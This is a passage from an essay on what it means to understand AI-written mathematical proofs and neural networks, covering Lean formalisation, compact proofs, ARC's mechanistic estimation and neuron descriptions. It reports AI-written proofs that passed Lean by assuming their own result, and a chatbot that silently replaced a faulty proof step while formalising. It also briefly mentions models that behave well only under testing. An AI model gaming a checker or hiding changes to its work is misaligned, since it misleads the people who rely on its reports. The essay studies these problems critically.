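Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, has given this view a philosophical basis. In "Understanding Proofs" (2008), he treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as filling in a missing step, seeing which assumption a step needs, or using the same method elsewhere. Formalisation exercises several of these. For example, someone who formalises a textbook has to work out what it left to the reader with the word "clearly".

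Formalizing the derivative also requires working out which of Thurston's ways of thinking about it can best support the others. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, bases the derivative on straight-line approximation, so that one definition covers functions with one input and functions with infinitely many.

The experience of the German mathematician Peter Scholze is the best evidence that formalising a proof can explain something even to its author. In December 2020 he asked people to formalise one of his theorems because he was not completely sure of the argument. Six months later, Johan Commelin and others had checked the hardest part in Lean. Scholze then wrote that he had not previously understood why the argument worked. The team had needed to formalise a good deal of convex geometry, which made him see that his proof turned a problem about non-convex shapes into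 one about convex shapes. The check in Lean confirmed that he had been right, but he learned why the argument worked from the work people did to formalise it.

### Proofs written and checked by machines

In 2026, AI systems began to do that work. A proof in Lean is code, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* explains that because people can audit this program, nobody needs to trust whatever wrote the proof. But in one set of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had accepted, auditors rejected 19 because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can list every assumption a proof makes, so these placeholders are easy to catch.

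On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's answer is that it can. The company published its proof in a 166-page paper with Lean code, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports a consensus among mathematicians that the result is correct.

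They nevertheless told NPR that they had learned little from it. James Maynard, of the University of Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, of Brown University, complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, had hoped that a deeper insight into the equations would provide new tools for studying complicated flows. (He was also in a dispute with OpenAI over whether it had drawn on his work, which the company denies, but the others made much the same criticism.)

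The Lean code may not even confirm the argument in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's chatbot to put into Lean a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression gives 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

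In the Navier-Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues found a step that controls the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different calculation. They found another step for which the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim that the code does not show the paper to be right, but not that the paper is wrong. Hansen told the Economist, in an article that appears in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), that the code probably contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

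Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no machine can reliably translate ambiguous mathematical prose into formal language. They show that the task in general is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop, a standard example of a problem that no Turing machine can solve. The result covers all possible texts, so a person or a machine may still translate a particular paper correctly. But it means that the correspondence between prose and code needs a separate check, which Lean cannot provide because its input is only the code.

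### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them from a set of about 4,000 problems, and each solution took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. The Economist, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, and OpenAI published accounts of the model's reasoning for only ten. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* gives a higher figure, 300 formalised results. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

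Some of the results would be major achievements for any mathematician. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved it would immediately deserve a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Knowing that such a statement is true is valuable in itself, since others can build on it and stop trying to disprove it. But the writing was often no better than in September. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

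*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) offers a way to measure part of what such readers may be missing. Mathematicians shorten proofs with lemmas, smaller results that they prove once and reuse. In principle, one can replace each use of a lemma with its proof, which usually makes the whole proof much longer. Aryal measures how much of the possible shortening a formal proof achieves. AI-written proofs achieve 31%, compared with 73% for mathlib. Among proofs that do not use automatic search to fill in steps, the figures are 55% and 86%.

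If a lemma is worth reusing, it often captures an idea, so these numbers suggest that AI-written proofs isolate fewer ideas for a reader to take away. The comparison somewhat favors people, because many contributors have polished mathlib for years, and a mathematician's first draft might also score well below 73%. Shorter proofs also aren't always clearer.

### Whether understanding can come afterwards

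On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against the way AI companies were using mathematics. The version in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight because people needed insight to find one. Others would then discuss and simplify the solution until it was fit for a textbook. If machines can produce solutions without insight that anyone can use, the number of solved problems is no longer a reliable measure of new insight.

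*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) takes a stronger position, repeating an argument its authors first made in 1979. They see no use in knowing that an unreadable proof exists, even if the checking program is perfect and the formal statement is exactly right, because a proof is useful when people can discuss it and take ideas from it. This goes too far, since an engineer who needs to know whether an encryption method is secure can use a correct answer even if nobody can read the proof.

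Other mathematicians expect understanding to come after the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Scott Armstrong and the British mathematician Timothy Gowers see the change as one of order, with people taking some weeks to understand the Navier-Stokes proof after it appears. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), adds that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks interpreting a machine's proof may likewise take a community of mathematicians.

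"Some weeks" was optimistic, since mathematicians were still trying to follow the Navier-Stokes proof two months later. Nguyen's comparison also has a weakness. Each part of the classification had authors who understood it and could answer questions, even if nobody could hold the whole in mind, but a village that receives a machine's proof starts without such people.

The benefits that Gonthier and Scholze described came from doing the formalising, so people miss them when a machine formalises its own proof. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls that he learned a lot from trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, and took the differences between neighbours, 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, and the next differences are all 6. Without knowing any calculus,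 he had discovered a fact related to the one that differentiating x³ three times gives 6.

People can work on a machine's proof in a similar way. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) recommends isolating manageable pieces of a long argument and deriving them again by familiar methods, perhaps with help from AI, in the hope that this will eventually lead to simpler proofs that people can absorb. For the four-colour theorem, though, two decades of such work reduced Appel and Haken's list to 633 arrangements but never produced a proof that a person could check by hand.

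## Proofs about a small network: explanation without words

A proof that nobody can read may be good enough for an engineer who wants to know how often a neural network will fail. Some researchers therefore propose that an explanation of a network should be a mathematical object that a computer can check or calculate with, even if a person could follow none of it.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

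*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves statements of the form "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". One way to prove such a statement is to run the network on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof includes the whole calculation, so it is usually far too long. At the other extreme, proving that a network is at least 0% accurate takes no work but is useless.

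Someone who knows how the network works can do better than either. Suppose we can prove that a network for adding two numbers gives the same answer whichever comes first. We then need to run it on only one of 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, which nearly halves the proof. If the order makes a slight difference, we have to allow for the worst effect this could have, which lowers the accuracy we can guarantee. A good understanding of the mechanism should therefore give a short proof and a guarantee close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations researchers have found by other methods.

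### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had a single attention-only layer. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, few enough to test every one, and the networks got 99.92% right on average.

The researchers examined one network closely and then confirmed their findings on the rest. The network copies the numbers it receives towards the output, weighting each by the attention it gets. Attention grows exponentially with the size of the number, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. In the sequence 7, 18, 20, 3, the 20 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 18, or roughly 92% of the total, so the network outputs 20. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of attention that depends on position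 changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network's response to 7, 12, 40, 25 is a blend of its responses to simpler sequences, such as 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. If it gets all the simpler sequences right, it must get the original right. The proof therefore only has to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position.

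They also devised 100 sub-cubic proofs, which avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For example, some treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the network always meets the least favourable member. Others replace the full table of attention strengths with its main pattern, in which the strength depends only on a number's size. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

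| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | about 34 million | about 16,000 |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder worst cases | 34.9% | about 2 million | about 8,000 |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions are right. Running every sequence uses no knowledge of the mechanism, so it leaves 64 scores unexplained, one for each possible answer, on each of 16,777,216 sequences. The proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism left fewer unexplained dimensions and took less arithmetic.

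The guaranteed accuracy fell from 95.31% to 70.2%, although the networks were the same. In the remaining cases, the proof could not rule out a mistake. For example, suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two parts. On even numbers the first part is 10 and the second is 0, and on odd numbers the first is 0 and the second is 10. The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees only 0. If the second part depends mainly on whether the number is even, we can add its average for even or odd numbers, whichever applies, to the first part before taking the worst case. Gross and colleagues used a similar trick to raise the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of arithmetic.

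They also found that among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for networks whose attention strengths were closer to the main pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in guarantees. This supports their claim that a more faithful explanation gives a better proof, though it comes from one simple task on which all the networks had learned the same method. They acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

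### Small errors without a pattern

The table of attention strengths is a product of several matrices, which are grids of numbers. Its main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next, so ignoring the rest barely changes what the network does. To save more work, Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each matrix separately and then calculate an upper limit on the combined error. Because they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, this limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

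If a hundred parts of a network each introduce an error of 1, up or down at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10. In the worst case, they all go in the same direction and the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless somebody can show why the errors cancel. The problem is worse in a network with many layers, because each layer can magnify the errors from the one before.

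Better mathematics can recover some of the loss. In one group of proofs, the simplest way of bounding the errors guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the nearly 17 million sequences. A more careful method raised this to 63.3%. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why a network's errors don't build up.

Later work has not overcome this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, which is meant to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but has one set of features for many layers. Features that affect the same neuron cause errors in the proof. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron supplied on average 30% of the total contribution from all features.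 A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding activations. The recipe gives a meaningful guarantee for some single layers, but still none for a whole model.

Other researchers prove more limited claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in vision models and guarantee that each circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study language models and prove limits on a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing activations when words are replaced with synonyms. By retraining an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most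 active features. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Their method handles one layer at a time because existing tools cannot follow all possible inputs through a whole language model.

### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. To dismiss these, we would have to prove that they contain no hidden structure, and mathematicians often cannot prove that even about simple things. For example, nobody has proved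 that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has found any reason to expect another proportion.

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which is a best guess made by assuming that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. If we treat the digits of π as random, our best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. We can revise the guess if someone finds a pattern. Researchers who study circuits already reason this way. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron feeds strongly into a later neuron, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels its effect.

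Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a transformer that outputs the largest of ten numbers. Wu used the weights to track the spread of possible values through the network, without running it on any particular sequence. Where it was too hard to work out how two quantities varied together, Wu treated them as independent. The method estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. But when Wu added random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Treating the quantities as independent may have hidden some of the ways the noisy networks went wrong. Unlike these estimates, a proved guarantee can never be too high, though it is often much too low.

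### Counting surprise in bits

An explanation that is not a proof needs a different measure of quality. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have the explanation, and adds the coincidences that the explanation itself relies on:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and an event with probability 0.75 has about 0.415 bits.

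ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The same eight inputs go into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC considers four explanations, each of which builds on the one before:

1. **No explanation.** If every output were like a coin toss, 256 TRUEs in a row would carry 256 bits. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
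2. **The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × 0.415 = 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25 bits.
3. **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate, and in later layers both do or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so the explanation now costs 16 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree and raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. This leaves about 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.
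4. **The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so the explanation costs 23 bits. The bottom half now always gives the opposite result to the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left. The total is 23 bits.

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so stating it gains almost nothing until we notice the other pattern. The fourth explanation amounts to a proof. The second and third do not, but we can still use surprise accounting to measure how much each one achieves.

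ARC could be fairly sure that no explanation beats 23 bits because it had built the circuit itself, choosing the top half at random and deriving the bottom half from it. Trained networks aren't built this way, so ARC compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network's weights. If the surprise is no greater than that number, ARC regards the network as fully understood. A lookup table can meet this standard when there is no better explanation, as with Block's conversation machine.

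Counting the bits requires judgement about which features of a network count as coincidences and how likely each was. It is also easy to get a good estimate from an explanation that uses too many bits. Wu had not counted the bits for the ten-number transformer but strongly suspected that the argument would exceed its allowance.

### Competing with random tests

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more practical standard. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that an algorithm given a suitable explanation can always estimate this from the network's structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. An explanation could meet a simple version of this standard by just containing the answer,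 so ARC requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC wants such estimates mainly because random tests are nearly useless for detecting rare disasters. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of disaster is one in 10¹⁸, so we would need about that many tests to see it happen. If we know the three conditions, we can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in total.

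ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a network takes strings of 20 binary digits, and we have reason to expect an average output of 0. We try 100 strings and get 1 every time. We would ordinarily conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate is 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible strings, or about 0.0001, because nothing we know about the network's structure connects the strings we tried to the others. This estimate seems perverse if the network is simple and behaves consistently, but it makes more sense if training may have produced a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

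In May 2026, ARC reported its first clear success, for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks without attention. Its algorithm estimates a network's average output from the weights alone. For example, if a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero and its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The algorithm similarly passes averages, variances and more complicated statistics from layer to layer. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It does not yet work for trained networks, because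 it ignores patterns that training can make important.

Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Several are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and receives two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It does this roughly by subtracting one number from the other. In a perfected version ARC built by hand, the inputs 3 and 8 give the first position a score of 8 − 3 = 5 and the second a score of −5, so the network picks the first. ARC estimated from the trained network's weights that it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The explanation took about 40 bits, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

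ARC thinks it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters. It has not managed this for a model with 432 parameters, which receives ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of that model's neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest when one number is left out. But ARC has accounted for only 5 of the 16 neurons, and most of the others have too many connections for this kind of analysis. Testing the model on 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that doing as well from the weights, with the same amount of computing, would be a major breakthrough.

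In mid-2026 an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it in an estimate. Recovering an explanation from a trained network's weights may even be impossible, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore hopes to record the structure as it appears during training.

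Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* he says that everything a computer does very probably has a good explanation. He sees less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within six to twelve months.

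### Whether anyone has to understand the explanation

Suppose ARC succeeds in producing a file, as large as the network itself, that an algorithm can use to work out how often the network will do something dangerous. Critics can object that such a file explains nothing, because reading it would not help a person understand what the network does. Thurston thought people were left unsatisfied in a similar way after a computer had checked the four-colour theorem.

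ARC accepts the description but denies that it is a fault. *Competing with sampling* says that networks probably contain structures too complicated for anyone to understand fully, and that an explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. The explanation is meant for an algorithm to read. *AlgZoo* calls ARC's approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but says it may not be "interpretability". The published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests instead that the conjecture about random tests could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

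ARC's aim is reasonable, whatever we call it. A regulator who must decide whether a network's chance of causing a disaster is below one in a billion needs a reliable number, and a clear but incomplete description of the network would not provide one. English descriptions of neurons, for instance, are easy to read but usually leave out much of the neurons' behaviour.

The loss of human readers matters more than ARC's reply suggests, because the estimate still has to be reliable. In the example of the three conditions, the estimate of one in 10¹⁸ assumes that they are independent. If they always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A person who could read the explanation might notice that nobody had checked for a connection. If the explanation is unreadable, we have to trust the process that produced it. ARC does not require its estimating algorithm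 to verify the explanation, because it expects the process that observed the training to have recorded the structure correctly. We could check estimates of common events against random tests, and estimates for networks small enough to run on every input against complete counts. But we could not directly check an estimate of a very rare event in a large network, which is the kind ARC most wants. Compact proofs do not have this weakness, because a proof is valid whether or not people can read it.

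An explanation for algorithms also covers only the questions that someone has thought to put in mathematical form, while a person who understands a mechanism can notice things that nobody asked about. For example, Gross and colleagues' networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number below it. Anyone who knows this can see, as they couldn't from the 70.2% guarantee, that 40, 40, 40, 41 should be among the hardest sequences, because the three 40s together get nearly as much attention as the 41.

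## Rewriting part of a language model in English

ARC is willing to give up explanations that people can read. Other researchers still use plain English, but test it strictly. If an English description of part of a network is complete, another system should be able to do that part's work from the description alone. We can therefore replace the part with a second model that is given only the description, and measure how much worse the network performs. Two researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this in 2025 with part of a small language model. According to two recent philosophical arguments, no rewriting of this kind can be complete.

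### Arguments that no set of rules will do

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) draws on Wittgenstein's regress of rules for the idea that there is no rule for applying words, only usage. A network that learns to label pictures from examples picks up a usage in the same way, so he thinks looking for the rule behind its labels "seems doomed to failure". He adds that engineers turned to learning from examples because they could not write the rules down, and that a network confined to rigid rules would lose the flexibility that makes it useful.

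The regress concerns what makes a use of a word correct. It doesn't stop us from finding out what causes a network to produce a label, because the weights and the picture determine that. In one of Demichelis's own examples, all the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow, so a network may call any animal in snow a wolf. Researchers can discover this by working out which pixels led to the label. "Snow in the background makes the label 'wolf' more likely" is a rule about the network in plain English, and researchers can find it without resolving Wittgenstein's problem. Demichelis is more convincing when he says that such explanations are always partial, and he accepts that they are still useful.

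Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program from the 1980s that applied IF-THEN rules based on interviews with specialists.
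4. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

Whether a set of rules can match a language model depends on what counts as a rule. If any exact instruction counts, the model is already a set of rules. "Multiply this number by 0.37, add it to that one, and replace a negative total with zero" is an instruction that a person could follow with pencil and paper, and the complete list of such instructions reproduces the model exactly. By that definition, a set of rules can be as capable as a language model, and the history of expert systems shows only that the rules people managed to write in the 1980s were weaker.

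Cheng may instead mean rules short enough for a person to understand. Plausibly, no set of such rules covers everything a language model does, but the failure of expert systems is weak evidence for this. Their builders had to rely on what specialists could tell them, whereas someone studying a network can measure and change every number inside it. Researchers have already written down the clock algorithm, which a network learned from examples. Even if short rules must miss something, they might miss only the model's odd habits and still capture what makes it valuable.

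Cheng also gives a reason rules should fail, using Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng first grants that a thick enough manual could describe all this in theory, but later says that writing it down is impossible in principle, because the variables are continuous and each depends on the others.

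But quantities that depend on one another can have a very short description. If x is 1 more than half of y, and y is 1 more than half of x, then both must be 2. Newton's law of gravitation takes one line, and it describes how the planets all pull on one another continuously. A language model's numbers aren't continuous anyway, since a computer stores each with a limited number of digits. The remaining objection is that the manual would be thick, and it's an open question whether anyone could make it short enough to use.

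Cheng doubts that AI systems could help. He thinks that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself, and that a larger model used to explain it would itself need explaining. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, which is different from what a program can describe. Programmers can write a program, called a quine, that prints its own complete code. People can also test a larger model's explanation without understanding how the model arrived at it. The experiments below depend on this, because a language model wrote the descriptions in all of them.

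### Counting descriptions

A better argument for pessimism comes from counting. Consider functions that take ten bits, each 0 or 1, and answer yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so each function has a table of 1,024 answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different tables. Now count the descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters of ordinary computer text. There is one of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on:

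1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1

Each description specifies at most one function. The share of functions with a description under 1,000 bits, in English or any other language, is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1 ÷ 2²⁴, or one in 16,777,216.

This is true of functions chosen at random, but training doesn't choose them that way. The question "Are there an odd number of 1s?" specifies one function in 30 characters, although the function's table looks irregular. A language model is a much more extreme exception. Pythia-160M, the model in the 2025 experiment, has about 160 million weights, which take up roughly 2.6 billion bits at 16 bits each. Even for texts of only 20 fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table of its outputs would have about 10⁹⁴ entries. The weights therefore already describe the table in far fewer bits than it has entries. We can't learn from counting how much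 shorter a description could get, because counting only establishes what is true of typical functions.

The argument also assumes that the description has to be exact. For a random function of ten bits, we could store the first 614 answers and guess "no" for the other 410. About half of those guesses would be wrong, so a description 60% as long as the table would be wrong for about 20% of the inputs.

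Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies this trade-off between length and error. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). His "complexity gap theorem" states that an explanation significantly simpler than a model must give a different output for at least one input. If their outputs always matched, the two would be the same function, so the short program for the explanation would also compute the model.

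The theorem is correct, but the input on which the explanation and the model differ might be a line of gibberish that nobody will ever type. The shortest program may also be impossible for a person to follow. A network's complexity, measured by the length of that program, can be much lower than its size suggests, since a network with a billion weights might only check whether the number of 1s is odd.

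Rao makes the stronger claim that, for a random function, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right, because an explanation that stores 60% of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong on only a fifth. The proof multiplies a small probability by the number of possible explanations, but there are far too many explanations for the result to stay small.

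His comparison of general and local explanations is more useful. Suppose a function's output changes gradually as its inputs change. We can approximate it by dividing the range of each input into ten steps and recording one value for each combination. This takes 10 values for one input, 100 for two, and 10 billion for ten. If we only care about inputs close to one particular case, a single value may be enough. An explanation of why a bank's model refused one loan can therefore be much shorter than an equally accurate explanation of the whole model. Researchers still have to measure how much of a trained model's behaviour they can capture in a manageable amount of English.

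### Scoring a description by simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages in which the neuron was especially active, along with the activations, and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". Then, given only the description and a passage, GPT-4 predicted how active the neuron would be at each fragment of text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

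Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "We meet on Wednesday evenings" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2. A simulator given the description "days of the week" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97, even though the description doesn't account for the activity on "evenings".

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, though its scores rose when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neurons responded to them. The method also worked less well on larger models. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation without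 explaining the mechanism behind it.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as the claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. They then wrote some test sentences containing words that fit the description and others containing words known to activate the neuron.

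On average, only 64% of the words that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the description. The neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". Another neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to "small or minor changes", was just as active when the changes were major.

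Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. But the score came from ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. A random passage hardly ever contains "2001", so the mistake almost never lowers the score. Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between simulation score and accuracy in the new test was slightly negative, at −0.1.

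The new test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, however weak, while GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the strongest activations. Still, the descriptions clearly contained some information. They averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest, using the same kind of swap that other researchers used on XOR networks. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons hold the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and several other concepts, and chose the neurons in three ways.

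Neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect on most tasks as neurons chosen at random, and did better only for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had much more effect. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the effect, but that still meant changing hundreds of neurons at once. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

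### Replacing part of a layer with English

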